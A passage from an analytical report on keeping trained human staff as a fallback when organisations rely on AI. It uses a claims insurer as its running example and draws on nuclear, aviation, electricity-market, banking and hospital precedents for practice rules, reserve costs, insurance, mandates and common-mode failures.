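At ten claims a day, the quarterly practice would take each assessor two days. The whole team would settle 600 claims by hand, less than 1% of the 65,000 that arrive in a quarter.

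The insurer should adapt the shift rule to count claims that people settle from start to finish instead of shifts. An assessor could work seven full shifts, approve the AI's decisions in all of them, and get no practice at settling a claim.

The nuclear rules may change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), listed the operator licensing rules among those the NRC planned to revise. In September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight, partly to remove outdated requirements (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The minimum shifts, the annual test and the 40 supervised hours were still in force in July.

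### Counting practice or testing skill

A minimum practice requirement is easy to check and gives staff regular experience, but it doesn't measure how well they perform. An annual test does, but staff can prepare for it and then not practice for the other eleven months. The nuclear rules combine the two, and the insurer probably should as well.

The test can also show whether the minimum is high enough. Gan and Gan argue that practice rules should secure the level of unaided skill the organisation needs until help arrives. The insurer could start with 20 claims a quarter and raise the number if test scores fell below its floor.

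The insurer could also test how much a given amount of practice helps. The pilot studies can't show this because none of them randomly assigned pilots to fly more or less by hand. The insurer could have 15 randomly chosen assessors settle 10 claims a quarter by hand and the other 15 settle 30, then compare their scores after a year. With such small groups, only a large difference would show up clearly, but several insurers could pool their results.

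### Simulated or live work

Assessors can practise on real claims or on copies of old ones. Real claims are up to date and involve customers who forget to attach documents or change their minds. Staff who know that a family is waiting may also take more care. But a mistake could hurt that family, and an assessor might wait years for a rare event such as a factory fire. Copies are safer, and they let the insurer choose which events staff practise.

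Reactor operators keep up their ordinary skills on shift and rehearse rare emergencies mostly in the simulator. The same division seems sensible for the insurer. Its assessors could settle real burst-pipe claims by hand, with a second person checking the larger payments, and rehearse disasters and unfamiliar frauds on simulated claims.

Occasional simulator sessions may not make up for a lack of everyday practice. All the pilots Haslbeck and colleagues tested had four simulator events a year, yet seven of the 27 captains strayed outside the limits. The content of the sessions matters too, since the captains' recent ones had not focused on hand flying.

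A simulator also has to be updated as the real work changes. US reactor operators can use one to gain some of the experience they need for a licence, but only if its models match the latest load of fuel in the reactor. Similarly, the insurer would need to update its practice claims whenever it changed its policies or repair prices rose.

Assessors who practise on real claims shouldn't choose the claims themselves, because they would probably pick easy ones on quiet days, much as a pilot might fly by hand only in good weather. The insurer's system could set aside claims at random, including some on busy Monday mornings.

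### Everyone or a core group

Every airline pilot has to be able to fly by hand, because only the pilots on board can take over when the autopilot disconnects. The insurer can wait up to 80 minutes before staff start work, so its managers could limit the practice programme to a core group and call them in when needed.

At this insurer, however, a core group would save almost nothing, because 25 of its 30 assessors must be at work to decide a normal day's urgent claims. If a tenth of staff are on leave or ill on a typical day, the group needs 28 members. A large firm with few urgent cases could manage with a much smaller share of its staff.

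A core group makes more sense for rare work. Suppose five of the 250 urgent claims each day involve commercial buildings. Four assessors could practise these regularly while everyone practised house fires and burst pipes. The insurer would need to replace specialists promptly when they left, since losing two would halve the group.

Training only a core group would also leave the other assessors approving the AI's decisions without ever making their own, and they might be slower to notice when the AI started making mistakes. To catch silent failures, the insurer needs people with some manual skill wherever it uses the AI.

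Rotation is another option. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flying more often, or letting them fly both. The insurer could leave travel claims to people and have each assessor spend a few weeks a year on them. This would also give new assessors claims to learn on. But they would all mostly be practising on travel claims, so they would still need separate practice on damaged homes.

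### Licences, inspectors and a stable task

Reactor operators need a licence, and one who misses the minimum shifts can't go straight back to the controls. An insurance assessor may need no licence to approve claims, and a manager who is short of staff can cancel a practice day without breaking any rule. The insurer could create similar but weaker pressure to practise by excluding assessors who miss their practice from the capacity it reports to its board. If six of the 30 assessors missed it, the reported capacity would fall from 300 claims a day to 240, too few to cover the urgent claims, and the board would want an explanation.

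The NRC approves each plant's training programme, can ask to see the tests, and may run the exam itself instead of accepting the plant's results. Without a regulator that looks this closely, the insurer would set and mark its own test, and managers who wanted a good result could make it easier. To prevent this, the insurer could ask an outside auditor to choose the claims and plant the errors.

Office tasks change more than control-room tasks. Regulators can list the faults that reactor operators should practise handling because the same kinds of fault remain possible for decades. The insurer may sell a new kind of policy every year, and fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working. The insurer may also redesign its claims process around the AI, so that the steps its assessors practise no longer match the work they would have to take over. Each redesign should therefore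 include a new manual procedure that a few assessors test.

Practice programmes are also designed for people who have already learned the skill. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings on controlling the aircraft by hand may not apply if airlines change how they first train pilots, for instance by spending less time on basic flying. Two days of practice a quarter would not be enough for the insurer's newest assessors, who have yet to learn to settle claims without AI.

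## What unused capacity costs and who pays for it

Practice days, tests and spare assessors cost the insurer money every year, even if its AI never fails. Capital may cost a bank more than deposits do, because shareholders usually expect a higher return, but the bank can still lend the money to a house buyer. An assessor waiting for the AI to fail, however, can't do another job in the same hours, so the economy loses whatever that person would have produced.

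A bank's liquid assets are a closer comparison. A bank that keeps £10 million in government bonds at 4% when it could lend the money at 6% gives up £200,000 a year (invented figures). Reserve power stations are closer still, because they need crews and maintenance even in years when they don't run.

### The insurer's bill

Suppose an assessor costs the insurer £57,500 a year in pay and overheads, or £250 for each of 230 working days. While the AI works, six assessors can approve all its decisions, and the insurer keeps the other 24 only for emergencies. This reserve costs £1.38 million a year.

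| Cost | What the insurer pays for | £ a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 24 assessors it wouldn't otherwise employ | 1,380,000 |
| Practice time | Eight days a year of manual work by each of the other six | 12,000 |
| Worse output during practice | 79 more missed errors, at £2,000 each | 158,000 |
| Training and tests | Courses, AI-off exercises and an outside auditor | 150,000 |
| Old tools and licences | Claims software that works without AI, spare user accounts and stored policy summaries | 300,000 |
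| **Total** | | **2,000,000** |

Practising without the AI leads to more missed errors because the AI does this work better than people do. At 20 claims per assessor per quarter, the team settles 2,400 claims a year by hand. If 8% of them contain an error, the same rate as among the urgent claims, there are 192 errors to catch. Assessors catch about 91% of errors with the AI and 50% without it, so practice lets through about 79 more errors a year. The insurer could catch most of these by having the AI check each practice claim after the assessor has decided it.

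Pay makes up more than two thirds of the reserve's cost, so the total depends mostly on what the 24 assessors do on ordinary days. If 12 of them handle complaints that the insurer would have to pay somebody to handle anyway, the reserve costs £1.31 million instead of £2 million. A reserve is cheapest when its members do useful work that can wait for a fortnight. But complaints can't wait for a year, so the insurer can count on this saving more safely for a short outage than for a long one.

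### Prices of standby capacity elsewhere

In an electricity capacity market, power stations and other suppliers receive a yearly payment for promising to be available when supply is short. Britain's system operator, NESO (2026), reported that the main auction in March set a price of £27.10 per kilowatt per year for 2029/30. At that price, the 40.1 gigawatts bought will cost consumers about £1.1 billion. The price was £60–65 in the previous three auctions of this kind. Energy UK (2026), the industry's trade body, attributes the fall to a larger surplus, with 44 gigawatts competing to meet a target of 39.4.

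Spare capacity was much more expensive in the eastern United States. PJM (2026), which runs the grid for 67 million people there, held an auction in July that reached its price cap of $325 per megawatt per day, or about $119 per kilowatt per year. The auction still left the grid 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard. Power stations take years to build, so offering a high price can't add them quickly. An insurer that needs two years to train an assessor could have the same problem.

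Most power stations in these markets also sell electricity, so the capacity payment has to cover only part of their costs. Germany has a separate reserve that is more like idle staff, because its plants are kept out of the electricity market and used only when the market can't meet demand, according to the grid operators' page *Capacity reserve*. From October 2026, every plant in the reserve will receive €100,000 per megawatt per year (*Publications on the 2026-2028 delivery period*), roughly three times the latest British price. Part of the difference reflects Britain's surplus, but a plant that can't sell its power also needs somebody to cover all its costs, as does an assessor with no other work. Even at this price, the German tender again missed its 2,000-megawatt target, as the energy company LEAG noted.

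Hospital capacity shows the difference between paying for equipment and paying for people. In January 2022, as the Omicron variant of Covid-19 spread, NHS England negotiated terms for using private hospitals if its own filled up. In *Request for direction on independent sector contracting*, its chief executive, Pritchard (2022), wrote that these hospitals could supply about 5,600 beds but probably staff only 2,000 to 3,000. The NHS would guarantee them £75–90 million a month. They would normally earn this money by treating NHS patients, so it was only partly a standby fee.

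If the NHS took over the hospitals' full capacity, the cost would rise to around £175 million a month. That is about £31,000 per bed, or between £58,000 and £88,000 per staffed bed. Pritchard warned that this was much more expensive than an NHS bed. Because the value for money was uncertain, she asked the health secretary for a formal direction to go ahead.

Trauma centres need specialist teams ready at all hours. An older US study, cited in *Trauma Center Staffing, Infrastructure, and Patient Characteristics that Influence Trauma Center Need*, put the cost of keeping a trauma centre ready at $2.7 million a year, not counting the cost of treating patients.

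These prices don't show what the insurer's own reserve should cost. But they suggest that the insurer should ask for a price per claim that staff can actually settle, because desks and software licences are easier to buy than staff who can do the work.

### When the reserve pays for itself

Suppose a long outage would cost the insurer £30 million without the reserve and £10 million with it, counting compensation, wrong payments and lost customers. The reserve prevents £20 million of losses each time. If the chance of such an outage is *p* per year, it saves *p* × £20 million a year on average. This exceeds its £2 million cost if *p* is above 10%. In general:

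break-even chance per year = yearly cost of the reserve / loss it prevents

The table shows how the answer changes for rarer and worse events.

| Event | Loss without reserve | Loss with reserve | Loss prevented | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage | £30m | £10m | £20m | 10% (once in 10 years) |
| Worse outage | £90m | £30m | £60m | 3.3% (once in 30 years) |
| Disaster that staff can contain | £300m | £100m | £200m | 1% (once in 100 years) |
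| Disaster that overwhelms staff | £300m | £280m | £20m | 10% (once in 10 years) |

A reserve can be worth keeping for a once-a-century event if people could prevent most of the damage. In the last row, the loss is also £300 million, but staff prevent no more damage than in an ordinary long outage, so that event is no stronger a reason to keep the reserve. An insurer whose staff can settle 300 claims a day may not save ten times as much in a disaster ten times as bad.

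The same reserve can help in several kinds of failure, so the insurer should add up the savings from all of them. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of a ten-day switch-off in which the staff would save £2 million, a 5% chance of a long outage in which they would save £20 million, and a 1% chance of a worse one in which they would save £60 million. The average yearly savings are £0.4 million, £1 million and £0.6 million. Together they just cover the reserve's £2 million cost, which none of the three events would justify alone.

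This calculation holds only if the reserve works. If staff have only a 50% chance of still having the skills when the AI fails, the reserve prevents an average of £10 million in losses in a long outage instead of £20 million, and the chance of a long outage at which the reserve breaks even doubles to 20%. A firm that pays for reserve staff but never tests them may be wasting most of the money.

Nobody has good figures for the chance of a long outage. The AI outages of 2026 described earlier lasted hours, and firms have not relied on these systems long enough to show how often an outage might last weeks. The calculation is still useful, because managers may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above or below 10% than to estimate it exactly.

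Even a reserve that pays for itself on average can look like a waste for years. If the chance of a long outage is 10% per year, the insurer has a 35% chance of going ten years without one. It would then have spent £20 million with little benefit, and the reserve would be an obvious candidate for cuts if a new chief executive wanted savings.

### Whom a firm keeps in practice

The break-even treats the reserve as one block, but a firm also has to decide which workers to keep in practice. In the two-period model by Singh and colleagues, all the workers in question are worse at the task than the AI, so involving them lowers output now but can preserve or build skill. While the AI works, output is

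α − δ*h*(α − *s*)

where α is the share of tasks the AI completes correctly, *s* is the share the worker would complete alone, *h* is how involved the worker is (from 0 to 1), and δ is how much that involvement affects the result. When the AI fails, output is simply *s*.

Suppose the AI completes 90% of claims correctly and an assessor would complete 50%, with δ at 0.5. If the assessor is fully involved, output falls from 90% to 70%. If the assessor's involvement, *h*, is 0.4, output falls only to 82%. The firm accepts this loss if the skill gained is worth more in the next period.

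If workers can't change jobs, skill matters to the firm only as a fallback. Singh and colleagues prove that the firm then picks a target level of skill and gives the most practice to the weakest workers, because in the model they have the most to learn and improving their skill adds least to the wage bill. If the insurer's target were ten claims a day by hand, it would give a lot of practice to an assessor who manages six, a little to one who manages nine, and none to one who manages 15 and would still manage more than ten after losing some skill.

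A more reliable AI reduces this practice because the firm will need the fallback less often. Improving the quality of the AI's work has no effect on it, because the worker's skill is needed only when the AI is off.

The model assumes that workers don't affect one another's output, so it leaves out one reason to keep the best people in practice. It doesn't account for the assessor who teaches newcomers or the only one who understands factory fires. An insurer that let its best assessors lose their skills might have nobody left to train the others.

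The pattern can reverse when workers can move between two firms. Both firms in the model pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete for workers by offering jobs that build more skill. Involving workers just below the AI's level reduces output the least, and extra skill raises these workers' future wages the most. In the model's final period, when the firms no longer need to prepare for a later failure, they give these stronger workers the most practice. This result holds only under further conditions on wages and skill, and it doesn't cover the weakest workers.

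Job mobility also changes the effect of better AI. When workers can change jobs, a more capable AI leads to more practice because they have more to learn from it. A more reliable AI can increase or reduce practice. In one numerical example, practice peaks when the AI fails about half the time, because of the model's assumption that people learn best from a mix of working with the AI and covering for it. If an AI already fails rarely, making it more reliable reduces practice whether or not workers can change jobs.

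Worker mobility can also discourage practice altogether. If workers care little about the skills a job builds, a firm that trains them gains few recruits and may lose the benefit to a rival. In one of the examples, two firms are identical, but one keeps its workers fully involved and earns 7.465 per worker, while the other leaves everything to the AI, benefits from the skill its rival has built, and earns 7.732, about 4% more. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the result shows that free-riding is possible, but not that it is likely with today's AI.

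The insurer could spend two years training assessors and then lose them to a competitor that free-rides by training nobody. Insurers could reduce this problem by all paying into a shared training fund, whether they train assessors themselves or hire them from other firms.

### Why insurance money proves little about skill

A firm could also buy insurance against the harm its AI might do, which would help pay for a failure. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, argues that this gives customers very little assurance that the firm can cope with a failure unless the underwriter, the company selling the insurance, inspects the firm's staff.

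The model covers professional firms that use AI, such as a group of radiologists who read scans for hospitals. A hospital can't tell from a well-written report whether anyone in the group could have caught a mistake by the AI. The group can offer evidence of its skill by promising to pay damages if a mistake gets through. Skilled radiologists catch more mistakes and expect to pay less often, so the promise is cheaper for them than for a group that has let its skills decline.

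In Bauer's main scenario, the AI fails in 25% of cases and the client can prove 60% of the failures that nobody catches. Skilled staff catch 83.8% of failures and unskilled staff 17.3%. A promise to pay £1 million for a proven failure would cost the skilled group an average of about £24,000 per job (25% × 60% × 16.2% of £1 million) and the unskilled group about £124,000. This difference of about £100,000 makes the promise informative.

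But a promise is worth no more than the group can pay. Suppose the group has £1 million of its own and an underwriter adds £9 million, charging 25% more than the losses it expects. The table applies Bauer's formula to these invented amounts.

| Who backs the promise | Size of promise | Extra cost to an unskilled group |
|---|---|---|
| The group alone | £1m | £100,000 |
| The group and an underwriter that doesn't inspect | £10m | £100,000 |
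| The group and an underwriter whose audit reveals skill half the time | £10m | £661,000 |
| The group and an underwriter whose audit always reveals skill | £10m | £1,222,000 |

With an underwriter that doesn't inspect, the promise is ten times larger, but the group bears only a tenth of it. The underwriter covers the rest and charges skilled and unskilled groups the same premium, so the premium doesn't distinguish them by skill. If the underwriter inspects, it charges the unskilled group more, which widens the difference in cost between the two groups.

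The size of this difference determines the range of job sizes for which one promise can distinguish skilled groups from unskilled ones. On a small job, the promise costs a skilled group more than it gains. On a very large one, even an unskilled group would make the promise to win the work. Money from an underwriter that doesn't inspect can't widen the range, though it may shift the range towards larger jobs, especially when the underwriter charges the whole profession one price and skilled groups therefore subsidise unskilled ones.

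Insurance can also weaken the incentive to stay skilled, because a group that has passed on most of its losses gains less from preventing them. Inspections partly offset this by earning skilled groups lower premiums. But Bauer shows that an underwriter acting alone has no reason to inspect. Inspections cost money, and an underwriter that charges the whole profession one price would also lose the extra premium it collects from skilled groups, so someone else has to pay for inspections or require them.

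Bauer is affiliated with Aegis Compliance and Strategies, a company in Tallinn, Estonia. Judging by its name, the company might benefit if underwriters had to check more. The paper includes its assumptions and proofs, so readers can examine the argument, but the possible commercial interest is relevant when weighing its advice to regulators.

The numbers in the model are scenario values, not estimates. No study has measured how the amount of practice staff get affects the share of mistakes they catch. A firm in the model can make only one standard promise or none, and there may also be an outcome in which neither skilled nor unskilled firms make one. The scenario gives only modest support for intensive audits. Once Bauer includes their assumed cost, the best audit for society as a whole reveals a firm's skill only 8% of the time.

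If the claims insurer bought £30 million of cover against AI outages, it could compensate customers, but the policy wouldn't get any claims settled. The policy also wouldn't be evidence to a regulator that staff could settle 300 claims a day, unless the underwriter had watched them do it.

### The case against a requirement

A government could require firms to keep a human reserve, but this would force some of them to waste money. The insurer could instead spend its £2 million on 34 more people who do useful work every day, or on lower premiums. Customers might also get worse service, because people would be doing work that AI does better. Singh and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of many experiments, which found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when that was the AI.

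The money might also do more good if firms spent it on making the AI more reliable. If the chance of a long outage is 12% a year, the £2 million reserve saves £2.4 million a year on average, more than it costs. A second AI provider costs only £0.3 million and cuts that chance to 6%, which saves £1.8 million. Once the insurer has the second provider, the human reserve would save only £1.2 million a year, so a rule that made the insurer keep it would waste £0.8 million a year.

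This is a good argument against requiring every firm that uses AI to keep people in reserve. The panel that reviewed the UK's flight-plan failure reached a similar judgement about extra staff for manual entry.

The argument is weaker for services where a failure does serious harm. A second provider prevents ordinary outages, so the remaining ones may be those in which the insurer can't trust any AI, and these could last longer. If such an outage costs £60 million without staff and £20 million with them, the reserve saves an average of £2.4 million a year even if the chance of an outage is only 6% a year, which is enough to justify its cost again. Staff may also lose more skill as the AI becomes more reliable, which would make the remaining failures worse.

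Owners also don't bear the whole cost of a disaster. Suppose the insurer has £120 million of capital and faces the disaster in the earlier table, which costs £300 million without the reserve and £100 million with it. Shareholders can lose only the insurer's capital, so they would lose £120 million without the reserve and £100 million with it. Of the £200 million the reserve saves, £20 million goes to them and £180 million to policyholders and other creditors who would otherwise have gone unpaid. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the reserve is worth £2 million a year to everyone together but only £0.2 million to the shareholders, who would sensibly refuse to pay for it.

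The lost productivity also depends on how firms keep people in practice. The insurer's practice claims are less than 1% of the total. Some methods cost even less, such as Shell's requirement, mentioned by Singh and colleagues, that early-career employees frame a problem before using AI. Most of the cost comes from employing people who have nothing else to do, and a good rule would let firms avoid that where they can.

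### Mandates, insurance and public payment

A mandate, insurance and public payment all pay for a reserve in different ways, and each can fail differently.

| | Who pays first | What the money buys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The firm | A level of service or skill set by a regulator | Firms may comply only on paper |
| Insurance | The firm, through premiums | Compensation after a failure | It doesn't keep the service going, and may weaken the reason to stay skilled |
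| Public payment | Taxpayers, or all customers through a levy | Capacity promised in advance | The capacity may not exist |

A mandate removes the advantage of firms that keep no reserve. If only one insurer spends £2 million a year on a reserve, it must recover about £7.70 on each of its 260,000 yearly claims, and rivals can undercut it. If all insurers face the mandate, most of the cost probably ends up in everyone's premiums. The mandate should specify the service that must continue, as Australia's does, and let firms meet it with people, a second provider or fixed rules. A minimum number of staff would be easier to check but would rule out the cheaper solutions. A minimum level of skill, like the detection floor described earlier, makes more sense where human judgement is the only fallback left.

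Insurance is better suited to the financial losses that remain after a firm has kept its urgent services running. Underwriters could also encourage practice by giving discounts for good results in exercises with the AI switched off. They may not pay for these exercises themselves, so a regulator could set a common standard that would let firms buy an exercise every underwriter accepted.

Public payment makes most sense when a reserve protects many people beyond the firm's own customers, as a hospital's does, but it can also go badly wrong. In 2020 the German government promised hospitals €560 a day for every bed they kept free and €50,000 for each extra intensive-care bed (Bundesregierung, *Hospitals and medical practices to be strengthened*). The payments for empty beds came to €10.2 billion that year, according to federal audit findings quoted in *Bundesrechnungshof rechnet nach* (2021).

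The extra intensive-care beds cost more than €680 million, enough for about 13,600 beds at €50,000 each. Yet four years later Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof (2024), found that the health ministry couldn't say how many intensive-care beds physically existed. The health minister, Karl Lauterbach, conceded that it had been a mistake to think beds and ventilators were enough, because the bottleneck was specialist staff (*Lauterbach räumt Fehler bei Intensivbettenversorgung ein*).

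Electricity markets offer a better model. The US grid operator PJM pays for a power station's maximum output, adjusted for how reliably the plant is likely to perform when the risk of a shortage is highest. A public payment for human reserves could work the same way, based on the results of an unannounced test. For the insurer, £2 million a year for the capacity to settle 300 claims a day is about £6,700 per daily claim. If the test found that staff could settle only 240 a day, the payment would fall to £1.6 million.

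## When many organisations need their fallback at once

Most of the insurer's £2 million reserve pays for 24 assessors who have little to do while the AI works. Sharing such people with other firms would be much cheaper. Suppose the insurer lets the 24 go and keeps only the six who approve the AI's decisions. These six can settle 60 claims a day by hand. The insurer also signs an agreement with a staffing agency for up to 40 temporary claims handlers, who can each settle only six claims a day because they don't know its policies well. They would add 240 claims a day, so the insurer can still report a capacity of 300.

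### Ten insurers and one agency

Nine other insurers of the same size make the same agreement with the same agency, which has 100 handlers. If one insurer loses its AI, the agency can send it the agreed 40 handlers, and it can do this for two insurers at once. If all ten lose their AI together, they ask for 400 handlers, and the agency can send each insurer only ten, a quarter of what that insurer planned for. Each insurer then settles 120 claims a day, fewer than half of its 250 urgent ones.

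How much this matters depends on how often failures coincide. Suppose each insurer has a 1% chance of needing the handlers in any fortnight. If the failures are independent, three or more insurers will need them at once in about one fortnight in 8,800, or less than once in 300 years. If all ten insurers use the same AI and always lose it together, each insurer's risk is still 1%, but the agency runs short in one fortnight in 100, or about once every four years.

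This second kind of failure is a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables many users at once. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect such failures with AI. A small number of providers can become single points of failure, and firms that use similar models may all make the same mistake. The insurers could also switch off working systems on the same morning if somebody published a way to trick the model they all use.

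### Why each insurer's own test would miss it

Suppose the first insurer holds an AI-off exercise in March. It calls the agency, 40 handlers arrive, and the team settles 300 claims a day. The second insurer does the same in April, and by the end of the year all ten have passed. Each test is honest, but all ten count the same agency handlers. A regulator who added up the results would find a capacity of 3,000 claims a day, but in a common-mode failure the insurers could settle only 1,200.

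A sector-wide test could find the problem without switching off any AI. The regulator would ask each insurer how many outside people it relies on and where they would come from. It would then ask the agency how many people it could send to each insurer if all ten called on the same day, and compare the answers.

The Bank of England (2024) used this method to study a shortage of cash. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would react to a sudden market shock. Many funds rely on repo, which is short-term borrowing against government bonds. More than half of the fund managers thought extra repo could meet at least some of their urgent needs. But the banks' answers suggested that over a third of these managers would have got no extra repo from any participating bank for at least one of their funds.

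The banks had cash to lend but held back mainly because each was being careful about its own risks, so adding up the available cash would not have revealed the shortage. Similarly, the agency might have 100 people on its list but find that 30 of them don't want to work through a crisis. A sector-wide test should therefore also ask some of the handlers whether they would.

The Bank's exercise was hypothetical, and the lack of extra repo did little direct damage in its scenario because most funds could use other cash. But the exercise revealed a mistaken expectation that no fund could have found by testing itself. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) applies the approach to another part of finance, and its final report is due in 2027.

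### How calm periods could increase dependence

The number of organisations that need their fallback at once may also grow over time. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how this could happen. The model draws on the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that long calm periods encourage people to borrow more, until the financial system becomes fragile.

Each person in the model has a certain unaided ability, which Meng calls cognitive capital. Each also has a cognitive debt, the stock of work that the person has produced with AI and could not have produced, checked or corrected alone. The model then works as follows:

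1. A period passes without an AI failure, so people think a failure is less likely than before.
2. Because they are less worried, they hand more of their work to AI.
3. They do less of the work themselves, so their unaided ability suffers while their debt grows.
4. As debt rises relative to ability, a crisis becomes both more likely and more harmful.
5. If no crisis happens, people become still less worried, and the process repeats.

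In a calm period, people update their beliefs by a simple rule:

perceived risk next period = (1 − λ) × perceived risk now

Here λ measures how strongly they react to the latest period. Meng's simulation starts with a perceived risk of 30%. If λ were 10%, the perceived risk would fall to about 10% after ten calm periods and below 4% after 20, even as the true risk kept rising.

Expected losses can grow faster than dependence because they are the chance of a crisis multiplied by the damage it does. If doubling the ratio of debt to ability raises the chance of a crisis from 5% to 10% and the damage from £10 million to £20 million, the expected loss quadruples from £0.5 million to £2 million.

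Dependence on AI can keep rising even after a crisis. If people have to keep up their output, they may respond to the AI's failure by using more AI, for example to check the first system's work. The next crisis is then at least as bad as the last one.

### The assumptions behind the result

This is a theory, and Meng chose the equations instead of estimating them from data. Several of the assumptions deserve a closer look.

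The gap between perceived and true risk depends on people judging the risk only by how often the AI has failed. Meng acknowledges that people who understood the whole process would not necessarily worry less in calm periods. The assumption that people judge by past failures is plausible, since Cecchetti and colleagues also warn that good performance in good times can lead to excessive trust. But people can learn about their dependence without a crisis. An insurer that held regular AI-off exercises would see its staff getting slower at working without the AI, however reliable the AI had been.

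The model also assumes that cognitive debt grows on its own, by 10% per period in the simulation, while ability fades by only 4%. Nobody has measured either rate for AI users. Without deliberate practice, the debt would keep growing even if people stopped using AI completely. That seems too pessimistic, because assessors who went back to settling claims by hand would probably catch up.

People in the model can reduce their debt through practice, but the proof that dependence rises in calm periods leaves practice out. Suppose a team has a debt of 100 units, which grows each period by 10 units on its own and by 5 from new AI use. If practice removes 15 units per period, the debt stays at 100. The proof therefore shows what happens when people don't practise, and we can learn little from it about firms that require practice.

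The claim about losses has a smaller problem. Meng requires the chance of a crisis to approach 100% as dependence grows, without the curve ever starting to flatten. No curve can do both, because one that never flattened would go past 100%. The formula Meng uses for calculations does flatten, so losses can grow faster than dependence over part of the range, which is all the formal result claims, but not necessarily over all of it.

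Finally, AI in the model gets worse as people use it more, partly because new AI systems learn from AI-written text. So far, though, AI has improved while its use has spread. Better AI would encourage people to use it even more, but it might also fail less often. The model leaves out this second effect because the chance of a crisis in it is based only on how much people depend on AI and how few providers dominate the market.

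The basic concern depends on much weaker assumptions. If managers judge the risk of AI failure by recent experience, and skills fade without practice, a long calm period will tend to leave a firm with less fallback capacity. The model doesn't establish how fast this happens or whether losses would accelerate.

### A buffer that shrinks as the risk grows

Banks face a similar problem, called wrong-way risk, when they stand to lose more from a borrower's default just as the default becomes more likely. For example, a bank might lend to an oil company and accept shares in another oil company as security. If the oil price collapses, the borrower may be unable to repay, and the shares will have lost much of their value too.

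Human fallback capacity carries wrong-way risk because relying more on AI both increases the work people would have to take over and reduces their ability to do it. The table shows how this might happen as the insurer automates.

| Claims the AI decides each day | Claims staff could settle by hand | Claims left each day if the AI stops |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600 | 400 |
| 800 | 420 | 580 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
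| 1,000, after the 24 spare assessors leave | 60 | 940 |

Making riskier loans doesn't in itself shrink a bank's capital, and the regulator will usually require the bank to hold more. The insurer could likewise require staff to practise more as the AI takes over more claims. Meng suggests a minimum ratio of unaided ability to cognitive debt, and tighter rules when AI use is growing quickly. But cognitive debt would be very hard to measure. A simpler rule would require staff to be able to settle all urgent claims by hand, whatever share of them the AI normally decides.

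The agency's pool could shrink in the same way. Its handlers are paid by firms that need extra staff on ordinary days. As the ten insurers automate, the agency has less work to offer, and some of the 100 handlers will look for other jobs. Those who stay may spend most of their time approving AI decisions for other clients.

Fewer people may also want to learn the work. Once people expect AI to take over a task, they and their employers have less reason to invest in the skill, even if AI can't do the task yet. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this anticipatory disinvestment in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

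### Losing influence while the service works

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about a different danger, that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government. They argue that these systems serve people partly because they depend on human participation. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to educate its citizens and listen to them. If AI did most of this work, that reason would weaken. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent because they depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

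This could happen without any AI breaking down or disobeying. Services might even improve, with faster decisions and less petty corruption, while people's votes, purchases and protests mattered less and less. The argument is theoretical. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this scenario and another by Kasirzadeh, notes that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption.

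A human fallback offers little direct protection against this loss of influence. It helps when AI is suddenly lost, but here the AI never stops, so nobody has a reason to call in the reserve. Having a reserve also doesn't determine who is in charge. The insurer could keep 30 well-trained assessors while its AI set the prices, chose which customers to accept and wrote the rules for paying claims. A few days of practice each quarter would not make the insurer depend on people in the way Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

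Competing firms would also be tempted to cut their human reserves, because reserves cost money. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps for the same reason, since firms and countries gain more by avoiding limits that cost more.

But a fallback can keep it affordable to withdraw AI. In the earlier example, a long outage cost the insurer £30 million without a reserve and £10 million with one. Suppose managers come to distrust the AI and expect it to do £20 million of harm if they leave it on. Switching it off would cost less than that only if the insurer had the reserve. The same applies to a government that wants to reject a supplier's new terms or enforce a law against that supplier. The threat to stop using the AI is credible only if the government can manage without it.

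Skilled staff also help an organisation understand what it has handed over. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, warned in 2026 that too little local expertise may weaken the local ability to govern and control payment systems that rely on foreign suppliers.

This benefit has limits. The insurer's original 30 assessors could keep up with urgent claims, but routine claims would start to miss their deadline after about four weeks. A supplier that knew this could wait until then. Organisations with a fallback also may not use it. In 2020, for example, banks protected their capital buffers rather than use them. A reserve makes it possible to withdraw AI for a time, but somebody still needs the authority and the will to do so.

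Human fallback may be more useful against the danger that Kasirzadeh describes, in which AI slowly weakens economic and political systems until some event triggers a collapse. If society still had enough trained people, they could help keep essential services running through that event.

### What electricity companies learned from Hurricane Sandy

US electricity companies have long shared repair workers. *Mutual Assistance 5 Things to Know*, from the industry body the Edison Electric Institute, describes a voluntary arrangement in which a company hit by a major power cut borrows workers from companies in unaffected areas. Each company can therefore employ fewer people than it would need to repair the worst storm damage alone.

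Hurricane Sandy showed both the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. Four days before the storm reached the coast in October 2012, Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York, asked other companies for 1,800 line workers and got 32. Three days later it asked for 2,500 and got 171, according to Claims Journal's *Utilities Lack Personnel to Handle Next Storm* (2013). Other companies didn't yet know where the storm would go, and American Electric Power, which serves 11 states, kept its crews at home until after it hit.

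Help did eventually come from a large shared reserve, but much of that reserve wasn't available in advance. Consolidated Edison used 5,600 borrowed workers and contractors to finish its repairs. The US Department of Energy (DOE 2013) reported that 67,000 people from 80 companies took part across all the affected states, and that within two weeks they had restored power to 99% of the customers who could receive it.

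A state commission that investigated the response found that utilities had too few field staff for large storms. It also wanted mutual aid to include contractors, whom companies had been hiring separately. The industry has since created a framework for disasters that affect several regions. Once the industry declares such an event, companies honour their existing commitments, and the framework then covers all available repair crews, including contractors (EEI, 2014).

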